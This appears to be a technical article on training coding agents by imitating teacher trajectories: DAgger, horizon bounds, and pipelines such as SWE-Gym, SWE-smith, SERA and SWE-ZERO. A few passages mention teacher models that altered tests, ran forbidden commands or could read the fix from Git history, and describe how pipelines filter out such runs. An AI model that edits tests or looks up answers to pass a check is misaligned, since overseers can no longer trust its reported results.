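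DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, trains the student on states that the student itself reaches. The first round is ordinary imitation of the teacher's trajectories. In each later round, the student acts, the teacher supplies the action it would have taken in every state the student reached, and the student trains again on all the data collected so far. In early rounds, the teacher can also take some of the steps to keep the student from reaching states that a better student would never see. The guarantee holds only if the teacher's share of the steps, averaged over all rounds, shrinks towards zero. DAgger outperformed earlier methods in tests on steering a car in a racing game and playing Super Mario Bros.

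### Mistakes in a code repository

Many deviations from the teacher are harmless. An agent that looks for `parse_duration` with a different search command still finds the same line. The 1% in the example should therefore count only harmful choices. These can include slight differences in wording, as in one of the two Django runs described earlier.

An agent can also undo most of what it does in a repository. It can revert an edit, rerun a script or open another file, and the environment's output often shows what went wrong. In one SWE-Lego recording, the teacher tried to view lines 345 to 381 of a file, and the tool's output showed that the file had only 380 lines. Tao and colleagues roughly measured the effect of such mistakes. Their pipeline normally repairs malformed tool calls automatically. Without the repairs, the teacher's average rose from 62.5 to 66.6 turns, and the share of valid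 trajectories fell from 30% to 29% on a sample of 100 tasks. The teacher needed about four more turns per task but may have lost no successes, since a difference of one task is well within the noise.

Recoveries like these appear in the training data. According to Tao and colleagues, expert trajectories rarely lead directly to the fix, and they contain invalid calls and wrong arguments that the teacher later corrects. The student therefore sees some states that follow a mistake. The SWE-Lego pipeline keeps the faulty steps in the context but excludes them from the loss, so the student learns the corrections without being trained to imitate the errors. However, a smaller student will also make mistakes that a strong teacher never made, and the trajectories contain no recoveries from those.

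Other mistakes are harder to reverse. Reverting an edit restores the repository, but the failed attempt stays in the context window and the agent can't recover the turns it used. Tao and colleagues found a correlation of −0.95 between the number of turns in a trajectory and the resolve rate, though harder tasks also take longer, so this does not show that wasted turns cause failures. The agent also can't revise a patch after submitting it. Some errors produce no message. For example, a fix in the wrong function can pass every test the agent can run because the tests that would expose it are hidden. The compounding argument still largely applies to these silent errors, because the agent has no reason to turn back.

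The pass/fail reward also limits the damage, because a coding agent can lose a task only once, while the quadratic bound adds a penalty for every bad step. If the student has a 1% chance of deviating from the teacher at each of 60 turns, its success rate can fall at most 45 points below the teacher's, even if every deviation is fatal. If it recovers from nine deviations in ten, its chance of avoiding a fatal one is 0.999^60, or 94%, and the largest possible loss is about 6 points. This estimate ignores the turns that recoveries use up.

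### Log-loss imitation without a horizon penalty

These calculations treat the error rate as given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, ask instead how the loss depends on the number of recordings. They study behaviour cloning, the usual name in robotics for imitation from recordings, with the same logarithmic loss that SFT uses. For a deterministic teacher and n recorded trajectories, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ

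$$J(\text{teacher}) - J(\text{student}) \leq \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

J is the expected reward, R is the largest total reward a trajectory can have, and |Π| is the number of policies the student could represent. The horizon does not appear in the formula, so if R and log |Π| stay fixed, a student needs no more trajectories to learn a 600-step task than a 60-step one.

The proof follows the teacher and the student until they first disagree. Until then both are in the same states, so the probability of at least one disagreement is the same whichever of them is acting. This avoids the usual difficulty of moving from the teacher's states to the student's. The student can lose at most R if they disagree, so its shortfall is at most R times the probability of a disagreement.

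The probability is small because minimising the SFT loss is maximum-likelihood estimation of whole trajectories, and the error of such an estimate shrinks in proportion to log |Π| / n, however long each trajectory is. The older derivation instead bounds the average error per step and multiplies it by the horizon, because the errors may fall in different trajectories.

The theorem depends on assumptions that coding agents meet only in part.

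| Assumption | Coding agents | Effect if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The total reward has a fixed maximum | Met, with a pass/fail reward | The shortfall can grow with the horizon |
| One set of weights serves every step | Met by language models | An extra factor of T can appear |
| The teacher is deterministic | Usually not met, because teachers sample their outputs | The error falls with √n instead of n |
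| The student can represent the teacher's policy | Doubtful when the student is much smaller | The horizon penalty can return |

Randomness in the teacher slows learning but does not make the bound depend on the horizon again. The main term in the bound becomes proportional to √(σ² log |Π| / n), where σ² is at most the variance of the teacher's total reward. For a pass/fail reward, that variance cannot exceed 1/4. Halving this term takes four times as many trajectories, compared with twice as many for a deterministic teacher.

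The assumption that the student can represent the teacher's policy is a more serious concern. SWE-Lego's students have 8 and 32 billion parameters, while their teacher, Qwen3-Coder-480B, has 480 billion. Foster and colleagues show that if even the best available student errs at some rate per step, a version of behaviour cloning that simply counts errors can lose up to R × T times that rate, however much data it has. With R = 1, T = 60 and an error rate of 1%, the loss can reach 0.6, so errors can again compound over a long task.

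Log-loss imitation avoids the factor T if some available student's distribution over whole trajectories is close to the teacher's in chi-squared distance. This condition is stricter, and it is hard to meet when trajectories are long. In the earlier example, the student's log-probability is 0.01 lower per token over 5,000 tokens, so the chi-squared distance is at least e^50 − 1 and the guarantee gives no useful bound.

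Foster and colleagues gave each imitator the same architecture as its expert, so that it could represent the expert's policy. The performance gap between imitator and expert did not grow with the horizon in a walking simulation or an Atari game. It did grow in a task that required closing a string of brackets in the right order, because longer strings required a more complex expert. Long coding tasks may be more like the bracket task, since the agent has to keep track of a growing number of findings and edits.

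The same analysis shows that DAgger's benefits are limited. When the student can represent the teacher, no method that lets the student act and query the teacher improves on the log-loss rates for every policy class. Foster and colleagues do construct exceptions for particular classes. In one, the teacher's first action is very hard to imitate, but a bad first action is easy to correct. A student that can query the teacher learns the correction from a few episodes, while one with only recordings needs many. A small model would be in a similar position if it could not reproduce a large teacher's diagnosis but could learn to recover from a poor one.

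### What the student learns first

An agent's failures during training show which parts of the work it learns from expert trajectories. Tao and colleagues classified the failures of their 8-billion-parameter agent over four passes through the training data. They checked whether the agent had reproduced the bug, opened every file that the reference patch changes, edited the right lines and finished within 100 turns. If it had done all this and still failed, they classified the fix itself as wrong.

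Early in training, the agent had not reproduced the bug in 39% of failures. This type of failure disappeared after the first pass. The share of failures from running out of turns then rose to the 35% mentioned earlier, and in later passes most failures were wrong fixes or edits in the wrong place. The resolve rate rose throughout, so the growing share of wrong fixes does not mean that the agent produced more of them. The order in which these failures became common also partly reflects how they were classified, because a failure can count as a wrong fix only if the agent passed every earlier check.

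Expert trajectories seem to teach an agent the working procedure quickly and diagnosis more slowly. This fits the feedback the agent gets from its environment. If its script fails to reproduce a bug, it sees the failure immediately and can respond, but if it makes a plausible fix in the wrong place, it may get no sign of the mistake.

Results from Li and colleagues suggest something similar on a smaller data set. They trained Qwen3-4B on 684 successful teacher trajectories, and its resolve rate rose from 11.2% to 22.9%. The share of tasks on which it submitted any patch rose from 52.1% to 97.6%. These figures imply that about 21% of submitted patches passed before training and 23% afterwards, so most of the gain came with the increase in submissions. This comparison may understate how much the patches improved, because the tasks on which the untrained model submitted nothing were probably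 harder.

### Training on recorded sessions alone

In both experiments the student was a pretrained language model that could already read error messages, so its ability to recover might have come from pretraining rather than from the trajectories. *SWE-PreTrain* (Chai, 2026) ruled out that explanation by training models from random weights, with no general pretraining and no reinforcement learning. The models made one pass over 1,756,559 recorded agent sessions, about 63 billion tokens. Each model then attempted each of 91 SWE-bench Verified tasks once, with a limit of 100 turns.

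A model with 22.8 million parameters, not counting its token embeddings, solved 3 of the 91 tasks, and one with 905 million solved 34. The tasks are an easier subset of the benchmark, chosen because at least three small models had solved each of them in earlier evaluations. Solving 34 of 91, or 37%, is therefore not comparable with scoring 37% on the full benchmark. If the larger model solved nothing outside the subset, it would score 7% on the 484 tasks that Chai could grade offline.

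The smallest model's successes were modest. In one, a function in the data library xarray returned a dictionary that the caller could change by accident, and the issue text suggested returning a copy. The model still needed 25 tool calls to make the fix, and it stayed on task throughout. Chai found no issue texts or original fix commits from the benchmark in the training data, but for 31 of the 484 tasks, the fix had some overlap with patches in the data.

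Chai describes the training as having no teacher. No other model generated or graded anything during training, but agents that could already do the work had written the sessions. The sessions came from 21 sources and from scaffolds including OpenHands, Claude Code and SWE-agent. Such collections can come from very large models. Together AI's *CoderForge-Preview*, which may not be among the 21 sources, contains 258,000 trajectories produced by Qwen3-Coder-480B. SWE-PreTrain is therefore evidence of how much a model can learn from recordings of other agents, but it does not show that a model can be trained without such agents.

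Chai also directly tests whether predicting recorded actions carries over to live work. Before running any benchmark tasks, it chose the architecture and training recipe by how well models predicted the tool-call arguments in 495 held-out sessions from 66 repositories absent from the training data. The chosen recipe then solved more tasks than a standard Qwen3 design, with 3 against 0 at the smallest model size, 23 against 15 at about 340 million parameters, and 34 against 25 at the largest. If covariate shift dominated, better predictions in recorded states would bring little improvement once the models acted on their own. The individual gaps are uncertain because each model attempted each task only once, but the chosen recipe did better at all four sizes tested.

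### Teacher corrections in the student's own states

Some mismatch remains. Li and colleagues measured it by letting their 4-billion-parameter student attempt 100 tasks and comparing its token probabilities with the teacher's in the states the student reached. During SFT, the average divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training on the teacher's recordings continued. Covariate shift may not be the only cause of this rise, because repeated passes over a small data set could also produce it through overfitting.

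Their remedy adapts DAgger to language-model agents. At each turn of a rollout, either the student or the teacher is chosen at random to act. Whichever acts, the pipeline records what the teacher would have done, and the student trains on those answers with the ordinary SFT loss. In the `parse_duration` example, the student might edit the wrong file in the fourth turn. The teacher's answer for the fifth turn would then show how to notice the mistake and revert it.

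A second variant, modelled on the AggreVaTe algorithm, lets the student run alone for up to 40 turns before the teacher finishes the task. Li and colleagues compared both variants with SFT and with on-policy distillation, in which the teacher grades the student's own tokens. The teacher was Qwen3-Coder-30B. The scores cover the 466 SWE-bench Verified tasks that their containers could run.

| Training method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
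|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| SFT on teacher trajectories | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| AggreVaTe variant | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger variant | 27.3% | 29.8% |

The DAgger variant beats SFT by 4.4 and 6.4 points at the two model sizes, which is more than noise between single runs would normally produce. Its lead over on-policy distillation, 3.9 and 3.6 points, is close to the limit of what noise would produce, but is more credible because it appears at both sizes. The smaller student submitted a patch on about 98% of tasks after training with either SFT or the DAgger variant, but 28% of its submitted patches passed with the DAgger variant, compared with 23% with SFT.

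However, the comparison with SFT does not isolate the effect of covariate shift. SFT used 684 trajectories, all with passing patches. The DAgger variant collected 512 new rollouts in each of five rounds, up to 2,560 in total, and discarded only those without a valid submission. Part of the DAgger variant's advantage may come from more varied data. On-policy distillation and the AggreVaTe variant had the same rollout budget as the DAgger variant, so comparisons among these three methods are cleaner.

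The teacher also kept much more control than in the original algorithm. It took every turn in the first round, 80% in the second and 60% in the remaining three, whereas the theoretical guarantee requires its share to approach zero. In the last three rounds, the chance that the student took any three given turns in a row was only 6%, so it mostly practised recovering from one or two of its own choices at a time. The AggreVaTe variant gave the student much longer stretches of consecutive turns and scored 2.5 to 2.8 points lower, a gap too small to settle which kind of practice is better.

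Frequent teacher turns help most at the start of training. An untrained student working alone often gets stuck early, and in on-policy distillation the teacher then grades attempts that are unlikely to succeed. After about 3,000 training samples, the smaller student solved 20% of a fixed set of 100 benchmark tasks with the DAgger variant and 13% with on-policy distillation.

*Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) evaluates a similar handover on software tasks. The student starts the rollout and an expert model takes over partway through. Only trajectories that pass the tests are kept for SFT, so in each one the expert succeeded from where the student left off. The paper concludes that agents need both expert demonstrations and data from their own rollouts.

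Unlike recordings, corrections of this kind require the developer to run live environments throughout training, as in RL, and to keep a teacher available to answer at every turn it supervises. They do not need the teacher's token probabilities, which on-policy distillation requires.

### Rewards for matching the teacher's next action

*Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses a different weakness of imitation, which is that the model must reproduce everything the expert wrote. The method splits a correct expert solution of N steps into N − 1 shorter problems. In each one, the model sees the expert's steps up to some point, writes its own reasoning, and then proposes the next action. The reward is the textual similarity between that action and the expert's, and doesn't depend on the reasoning.

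The six-turn `parse_duration` fix would yield five such problems. In the fourth, the student receives the issue and the teacher's first three turns, which end with the reproduced error, and has to propose an edit. Ordinary SFT would also train it to repeat the teacher's explanation of the faulty pattern word for word, but here it can reach the edit by any reasoning that works. This should suit a small student that can learn a large teacher's actions but can't imitate its reasoning.

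The similarity reward is also more informative than a test result on hard tasks. Even when every attempt at a task would fail the tests, it ranks the proposed actions by how close each came to the expert's. Computing it doesn't require running tests, only comparing two pieces of text.

However, similar text does not always have a similar effect. A correct pattern written in an unusual way could earn a lower reward than a near-copy of the teacher's pattern with one wrong character. Covariate shift also remains, because the student always chooses its next action after the expert's own steps. A student trained only in this way would get no practice in recovering from its own mistakes.

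## Producing expert trajectories

Recording expert trajectories requires tasks, an environment in which each task's code can run, and a teacher to attempt the tasks. The earliest pipelines used real bugs, a separate container for every task, and commercial models as teachers. Later ones use synthetic bugs, share containers between tasks, do without tests, or produce most of their data without running the repository's code. Scores have risen throughout, but base models and teachers also improved over the same period.

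### Real tasks with hand-built environments

*Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) released the first public training set that combined real repository issues with working environments. The team collected issues and fixes from 358 Python repositories, which gave more than 64,000 candidate tasks. A candidate is usable only once someone has installed the right version of every dependency and confirmed that the human fix passes more tests than the original code. This is slow because old code often needs old dependencies and Python packages have no universal installation method. The team did it for 11 repositories, none of them in SWE-bench. It took about 200 hours of human labour and produced 2,438 tasks, with 6 TB of container images.

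Two commercial models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then attempted the tasks in OpenHands, and Pan and colleagues kept 491 successful trajectories. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on these raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 7.0% to 20.6%. The 7-billion-parameter version rose from 1.8% to 10.6%, and the share of its runs that got stuck repeating one action fell from 39.6% to 21.0%. Scores were still rising at 491 trajectories, but the budget for running the commercial models had run out while tasks remained.

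The trained student could not yet replace its teachers as a source of training data. Pan and colleagues collected 868 of the student's own successful trajectories, added them to the original 491 from the teachers, and retrained the base model on the mixture. The score on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of the original benchmark, fell from 15.3% to 8.7%, even though every added trajectory had passed its tests.

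### Mining repository histories

Much of the labour in SWE-Gym can be automated. *SWE-Next* (Liang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) starts from pull requests (proposed changes to a project) that maintainers have merged. For each one, its pipeline runs the same tests on the code just before and just after the merge. It keeps the two versions only if at least one test goes from not passing to passing and none goes from passing to failing. A language model then writes the issue text from the code change and the failing tests.

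The pipeline tested 102,582 pairs from 3,971 repositories and kept only 2,308, or 2.2%. In 74.5% of pairs, merging the change did not improve any test result, and in another 20.8% the test run itself failed. None of the 294 candidates from the code formatter Black produced a usable task.

To save storage, the pipeline builds one environment per repository for each three-month period, on the assumption that a project's dependencies change more slowly than its code. It copies in the code for a commit only when a run starts. The whole collection took 30 hours to build and takes up 639 GB. Liang and colleagues estimate that a separate environment for every pair would have needed about 30.8 TB.

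It is less clear whether these tasks teach more than older ones. A 14-billion-parameter student scored 30.0% after training on 3,700 SWE-Next trajectories, against 26.8% for one trained on 3,300 trajectories from R2E-Gym, which is a set of training tasks as well as a scaffold, but the SWE-Next teachers were newer models. Liang and colleagues also compared the two sets using Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the teacher for both. A 7-billion-parameter student scored 8.2% when trained on 400 SWE-Next trajectories and 7.8% when trained on 400 from R2E-Gym. That gap is two tasks in 500, which is too small to support their conclusion that a stronger teacher does not explain SWE-Next's lead.

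### Injecting bugs into working code

SWE-smith avoids the search for usable fixes by starting from code that already passes its tests. A program breaks the code and reruns the tests. Any test that now fails becomes a fail-to-pass test, and the patch that restores the original code becomes the reference patch. A language model writes an issue describing the symptoms, and the teacher tries to solve it.

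All the bugs planted in one snapshot of a repository can share an environment. In the data that Song and colleagues assembled for SWE-Master, 14,103 SWE-smith tasks needed only 114 container images, while the 2,438 SWE-Gym tasks needed one each.

Tao and colleagues built the SWE-Lego data set from 18,409 real tasks, taken from merged pull requests, and 13,710 synthetic ones, which they made with two of SWE-smith's techniques. In the first, a language model rewrites the body of a function from only its header and documentation, often incorrectly. In the second, a program parses the code into a syntax tree and changes the tree at random, for instance by deleting a condition or swapping an operator. If it changed a plus to a minus in `parse_duration`, the function would convert "1h30m" to 1800 seconds instead of 5400.

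| Average per task | Real | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Files changed by the reference patch | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| Separate places changed | 9.5 | 1.3 |
| Lines changed | 138.0 | 18.8 |
| Tests that must pass | 87.0 | 52.1 |
| Valid trajectories per 100 tasks | 27 | 66 |

The real tasks are harder mainly because their fixes are spread out. An injected bug usually sits in one place and the agent only has to restore the old behaviour, whereas a real fix may need coordinated edits to several files. The synthetic issue texts may also be more helpful than those written by real users, because the model that writes them is given the reference patch, the tests and the error logs. As a result, the synthetic tasks supplied 9,100 of the valid trajectories and the real ones only 5,010.

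Injected bugs are not always easier, though. Song and colleagues' teacher models solved 45% of the SWE-smith tasks at least once, compared with 65% of the real tasks in the SWE-rebench collection. The number of attempts varied between tasks, so the two rates are only roughly comparable.

Synthetic tasks also make cheating easier, because the repository's Git history contains the code from before it was broken. SWE-Lego therefore deletes the entire history for these tasks, not just the later changes.

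Ordinary SFT on the SWE-Lego trajectories raised Qwen3-32B from 23.2% to 48.8%. For a fixed set of repositories, adding synthetic tasks increased both the number of valid trajectories and the student's score. Because the student also had more data, the higher score doesn't show that an injected bug is as useful for training as a real one. Tao and colleagues attribute most of the benefit to the real tasks and value the synthetic ones because they are easy to produce in large numbers.

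### Two runs of the same teacher

The methods so far all need a test suite, both to define a task and to check the solution. Shen and colleagues trained SERA on data that needs none. Nobody plants a bug either. The pipeline works in four steps:

1. It picks a function in the repository and one of 51 types of problem, ranging from faulty state management to unclear code. It tells the teacher that the function has a problem of this type, which may not be true. The teacher explores the code and changes whatever seems to fit, producing a first trajectory and a first patch.
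2. The same model reads its own trajectory and writes a request for the change, in the style of a pull request.
3. The teacher starts again from the unchanged code with only this request, and produces a second trajectory and a second patch.
4. The pipeline compares the two patches line by line.

After the first run, the teacher also judges whether its change matches the instruction. It rejects about 2% of its attempts. After a rejection, the pipeline tries another type of problem, up to three runs in total.

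The comparison in the last step measures recall, the share of the first patch's lines that reappear in the second:

$$r = \frac{|P_2 \cap P_1|}{|P_1|}$$

Suppose the pipeline tells the teacher that `parse_duration` has a problem with input validation. The teacher adds four lines that produce a clear error message for empty text, then writes a request for that behaviour. If the teacher's second patch contains three of those four lines, the recall, r, is 0.75. Recall does not penalise extra lines, and it gives no credit for a line that does the same thing but is written differently. It measures how closely the teacher repeated its first patch, so r can be high even if both patches are wrong. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, changing the minimum r required made little difference to the student's performance.

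The instruction is deliberately vague, and many of the resulting changes tidy code or improve documentation, as many real pull requests do. The vagueness also makes the supply of tasks almost unlimited, since any function can be a starting point. One pass over 121 repositories gave about 36,000 first-run and 36,000 second-run trajectories, and both kinds can serve as training data. A company could use the same method on private code that has few tests. However, the teacher still worked inside containers, and the 121 repositories came from SWE-smith, so they were already set up.

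Shen and colleagues compared their data with two other datasets, keeping the teacher and base model the same within each comparison. They included only their second-run trajectories with r = 1, so that their data resembled the other datasets, which pair issues with working fixes.

| | Against SWE-smith | Against BugPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-32B |
| Teacher | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 4 Sonnet |
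| Context length | 32K | 64K |
| Trajectories, SERA and rival | 4,776 and 4,776 | 5,319 and 5,819 |
| SERA's score | 30.0% | 48.5% |
| Rival's score | 25.3% | 49.9% |

SERA's lead over SWE-smith may depend on the base model, since SWE-smith's data did much better with Qwen 2.5. SERA scored 1.3 points below BugPilot's base mixture with 9% fewer trajectories, a gap that noise could easily produce. That mixture consists of real and synthetic issues from R2E-Gym and SWE-smith, so the comparison doesn't test BugPilot's own method of generating bugs. It does show SERA's untested patches performing about as well as data from pipelines that rely on test suites.

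### Trajectories recorded without running code

SERA's teacher could still run scripts, but in *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) generated most of their data with a teacher that could not. They pooled more than 180,000 Python tasks from existing collections. Only about 13,500 of these came with a working container, and a conventional pipeline would have had to discard the rest.

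Strong models can fix many bugs without running code. The teacher, Qwen3-Coder-480B, solves 59.4% of SWE-bench Verified this way, compared with 69.6% when it can run code.

In the first stage, SWE-ZERO, every task uses the same generic sandbox. The teacher can search, read and edit files, but the repository's dependencies are missing and the prompt forbids it to run Python, run tests or install packages. On the `parse_duration` issue, it would find the function, change the pattern to allow a space, reread the edit and submit, without writing a script to reproduce the error.

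The teacher made three to five attempts at each task, more than a million in total. A rule-based filter removed the 35% in which the teacher tried a forbidden command. Further filters removed attempts in which it hit the step limit, changed nothing, edited files that the task's tests also change, or misused the editing tool at least three times. About 600,000 remained, and Ludwig and colleagues kept two for each of 150,000 tasks. None of these 300,000 trajectories had been checked by tests. They typically had 10 to 30 turns and contained 40% fewer tokens than trajectories with execution.

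The second stage, SWE-HERO, continues training the same student on about 13,000 trajectories, most of them 20 to 60 turns long. They were recorded in full containers, one per task, and show the teacher writing tests, running them and revising its patch. This set also includes unsuccessful attempts, because Ludwig and colleagues thought it too small to filter by outcome.

| Training data | 7B | 14B | 32B |
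|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-ZERO only | 46.8% | 54.5% | 57.5% |
| SWE-HERO only | – | – | 55.7% |
| SWE-ZERO, then SWE-HERO | 52.7% | 60.8% | 62.2% |

The students are Qwen2.5-Coder models, and each score is an average of three evaluations. The 32-billion-parameter model scores 6.5 points lower without the first stage and 4.7 points lower without the second. Leaving out the first stage lowers its score even more on a benchmark in other programming languages.

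These effects are large, but the two stages differ in both kind and size, with 23 times as many trajectories in the first. The ablation therefore cannot show whether 300,000 trajectories with execution would have worked better, or whether the order of the stages matters. Developers may find it more useful to know that containers existed for only 13,500 tasks, and trajectories from tasks without them still added 6.5 points.

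Ludwig and colleagues describe the first stage as teaching the agent to reason about code and the second as teaching it to verify its work. This fits SWE-Lego, whose student model learned procedure before diagnosis. A small set of executed trajectories may therefore be enough to teach procedure, and the larger set can be used to teach code reading and diagnosis.

### Which tasks teach the most

The tasks in each of these pipelines were chosen for practical reasons. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tested the choice of tasks by comparing 95 sources. For each source, the team used a quantised (numerically compressed) version of the open-weight model GLM-4.7 to produce 10,000 trajectories, then fine-tuned a separate Qwen3-8B student on them. They ran each student three times on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks.

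| Source of tasks | SWE-bench Verified, 100 tasks | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith | 32.3% | 6.4% |
| R2E-Gym | 28.3% | 4.1% |
| SWE-Gym | 27.0% | 4.1% |
| Super User (questions about using computers) | 13.3% | 10.9% |
| Programming contests | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| AgentTuning-OS (the lowest-ranked source) | 0.0% | 0.4% |

The source of the training tasks made more difference than any other choice in the pipeline. Student models did best on the benchmark that resembled their training tasks, and training on contest problems, which involve code but no repository, was nearly useless for either benchmark. Training on injected bugs from SWE-smith even beat training on real issues from SWE-Gym, by 5.3 points. This gap is about two standard errors, and the number of available tasks may explain it. SWE-smith has about 50,000 tasks, while SWE-Gym has 2,438, so each SWE-Gym task would have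 to appear about four times to supply 10,000 trajectories.

Mixing sources improved breadth more than repository work. With the total fixed at 10,000, a mixture of the four best sources scored 8.2% on Terminal-Bench, compared with 4.5% for SWE-smith alone, but 29.3% on the SWE-bench subset, compared with 30.7%. The team also had GPT-5 answer the tasks and kept those with the longest answers, treating length as a sign of difficulty. Training on these tasks scored about 3 points higher on average than training on a random selection.

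The ranking of sources for imitation does not carry over to RL. A collection of short exercises, each asking for a single Python function, ranked 85th of 95 sources for imitation, with a score of 6.3% on the SWE-bench subset. But when Raoof and colleagues applied RL to an 8-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned on SWE-smith trajectories, the same collection was the best of eight sources, raising the score from 23.7% to 35.7%.

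### Stronger models as teachers

A better coding agent does not always produce better trajectories for training other models. Raoof and colleagues recorded trajectories from five models on the same mixture of tasks and trained Qwen3-8B on each set.

| Teacher | SWE-bench Verified, 100 tasks | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 33.3% | 8.2% |
| GLM-5 | 33.0% | 7.5% |
| GLM-4.7 (quantised) | 28.0% | 8.6% |
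| GLM-4.6 (quantised) | 26.0% | 6.4% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 21.7% | 3.8% |

GPT-5.3-Codex was the strongest of the five teachers on these benchmarks but produced the weakest student. Raoof and colleagues chose GLM-4.7 because its student came first when they weighted three benchmarks equally. On repository issues alone, the students of Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 scored about five points higher, so the choice of teacher depends on what the student is for.

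The experiment does not explain why GPT-5.3-Codex was such a poor teacher. One possibility is that its trajectories lacked the full reasoning. Shen and colleagues consider this reasoning essential to the quality of the data and note that providers of closed models often hide it. A student has less to learn from commands alone. Among the open-weight teachers, the newer GLM models did produce better students on the SWE-bench subset, so a teacher's strength is still relevant.

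The teacher's strength may matter only once there is enough data. Shen and colleagues compared GLM-4.5-Air with the stronger GLM-4.6 as teachers for the same 32-billion-parameter student. With small and medium amounts of data, the students scored about the same. With the full amount, the student taught by GLM-4.6 reached 49.5%, while the other levelled off at 46.6%. An 8-billion-parameter student scored 31.7% with either teacher.

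### How scores grow with more data

In SWE-Master, the resolve rate of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B rose from 6.2% with no fine-tuning to 57.8% with about 60,000 training examples. Each doubling of the data added roughly the same number of points until the curve flattened after 48,000 examples. The average number of turns per task also fell from 115 to 94.

The figure of 60,000 probably counts the same trajectories more than once. Song and colleagues list 12,567 trajectories in their final training set and trained for five epochs, for a total of about 62,800 examples. If so, the flattening may show only that a fifth pass over the same trajectories adds little, while new trajectories might still have helped.

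The curve for SWE-ZERO covers a wider range of data sizes. The 14-billion-parameter student scored 42.1% with data from 4,000 pull requests and 49.1% with data from 150,000, and most of the gain came before 32,000. Each doubling of the number of pull requests added 1.3 points on average, about the size of the noise between single evaluation runs. The final SWE-ZERO-14B model scores 54.5% with the same 150,000 pull requests, so its training must have differed in some other way, perhaps by using two trajectories per pull request.

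Raoof and colleagues first expanded a set of 10,000 trajectories by recording more attempts at the same tasks. Between 31,600 and 100,000 trajectories, the score on the SWE-bench subset rose by 3 points and the Terminal-Bench score fell by 2, both within the margin of error. Using more sources did not reliably help either. At 100,000 trajectories, a 32-billion-parameter student scored 45.3% with four sources, 49.0% with eight and 40.3% with sixteen.

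Rewriting some of the tasks worked better. One of the four task sources, a forum about the Tezos blockchain, had only 997 distinct questions. A language model rewrote these into more than 21,000 versions without adding new underlying problems. With the rewritten tasks, increasing the data from 31,600 to 100,000 trajectories added 7.7 points on the SWE-bench subset and 5.0 on Terminal-Bench. The resulting 32-billion-parameter agent scores 54.0% on the full SWE-bench Verified.

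Reworded questions about a blockchain are unlikely to have made an agent so much better at repairing Python libraries, and rewriting task descriptions had brought no reliable gain at 10,000 trajectories. The larger data set also guaranteed at least one attempt at every distinct task and included more attempts at tasks to which a small model gave long answers. Some of the improvement may therefore come from covering all the tasks and favouring the harder ones.

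## Choosing which trajectories to train on

Most pipelines keep a teacher's trajectory if its patch passes the tests. Some also select by task difficulty, by how efficiently the teacher worked, or by whether it solved the task without looking up the fix or altering the tests. These criteria can conflict. For example, teachers need fewer turns on easy tasks, so favoring short trajectories tends to remove hard tasks.

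If a model trained on filtered trajectories outperforms one trained on a random selection of the same size, the filter picked better examples. To tell whether it was worth discarding the other trajectories, we need to compare the filtered model with one trained on all of them.

### Attempts that pass and attempts that fail

Tao and colleagues tested two changes to the usual pass/fail filter on their 8-billion-parameter student.

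| Training data | Trajectories | Resolve rate |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts that passed the tests | 14,600 | 40.4% |
| The same, without low-quality passes | 14,100 | 41.0% |
| The same, plus failed attempts that found the right files | 18,100 | 42.2% |

The low-quality passes include attempts that modified the tests. In the added failures, the teacher found every file that needed changing but did not fix the bug. In such an attempt on the `parse_duration` issue, the teacher would open the right file and then write a pattern that still rejects the space.

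The two gains amount to three and six tasks out of 500, so either could be noise between single runs. The last step also enlarges the data set by 28%. If SWE-ZERO's growth of 1.3 points per doubling applied here, that much extra data would add about half a point whatever it contained. Adding the failed trajectories did no visible harm, but a fairer test would have added 4,000 more successful trajectories to one training set and 4,000 failed ones to another.

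Shen and colleagues varied the strictness of the check. They set four minimum levels of line recall, from 0 (no check) to 1 (every line of the first patch reappears), and trained separate students on the second-run trajectories that met each level. The four levels produced similar scores at every training-set size, up to 7,400 trajectories. First-run trajectories, which have no reference patch to match, did about as well.

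They tested for a difference with the Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all the scores together and measures how far apart the groups' average ranks are. The result was H(3) = 7.19, p = .066. If the threshold made no difference, chance would produce a spread at least this large about 7% of the time. The result narrowly misses the usual 5% cutoff for significance, but it does not show that the thresholds are equally good.

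Four thresholds with three seeds each give only twelve scores. At the median standard deviation of 1.2 points, the difference between two thresholds has a standard error of about one point, so the experiment could easily miss a true difference of two points. The reported effect size of 0.52 is also large, with the threshold accounting for roughly half of the variation in ranks. The thresholds' scores span 2.9 points, which is 2.4 times the median standard deviation. Shen and colleagues take this range as a sign of equivalence, although by their own rule of thumb a ratio above 2 suggests a real effect.

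If there is a real difference, however, it may not favour strict checking. Shen and colleagues judged the unchecked trajectories at least as good as the checked ones, and used the unchecked ones for their final models. The experiment therefore gives no sign that verification helps, but it cannot rule out a benefit of a point or two.

The null result may also have occurred because r does not measure correctness. Across 1,036 evaluations on SWE-bench Verified, Shen and colleagues found that line recall correlates very strongly with resolve rate, which shows that better agents reproduce more of the maintainers' lines. The correlation is weaker evidence that r separates right from wrong patches in SERA's data, where the reference patch may itself be wrong.

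Their explanation is that an attempt with a faulty patch can still show how to turn an intention into a relevant edit. They add that verification may become necessary once the student has learned all the skills it can from unverified trajectories. This fits SWE-Lego, whose student learned procedure before diagnosis. A trajectory with a wrong patch can demonstrate good procedure but is a poor example of diagnosis, so the harm from wrong patches might appear only with stronger students or more data.

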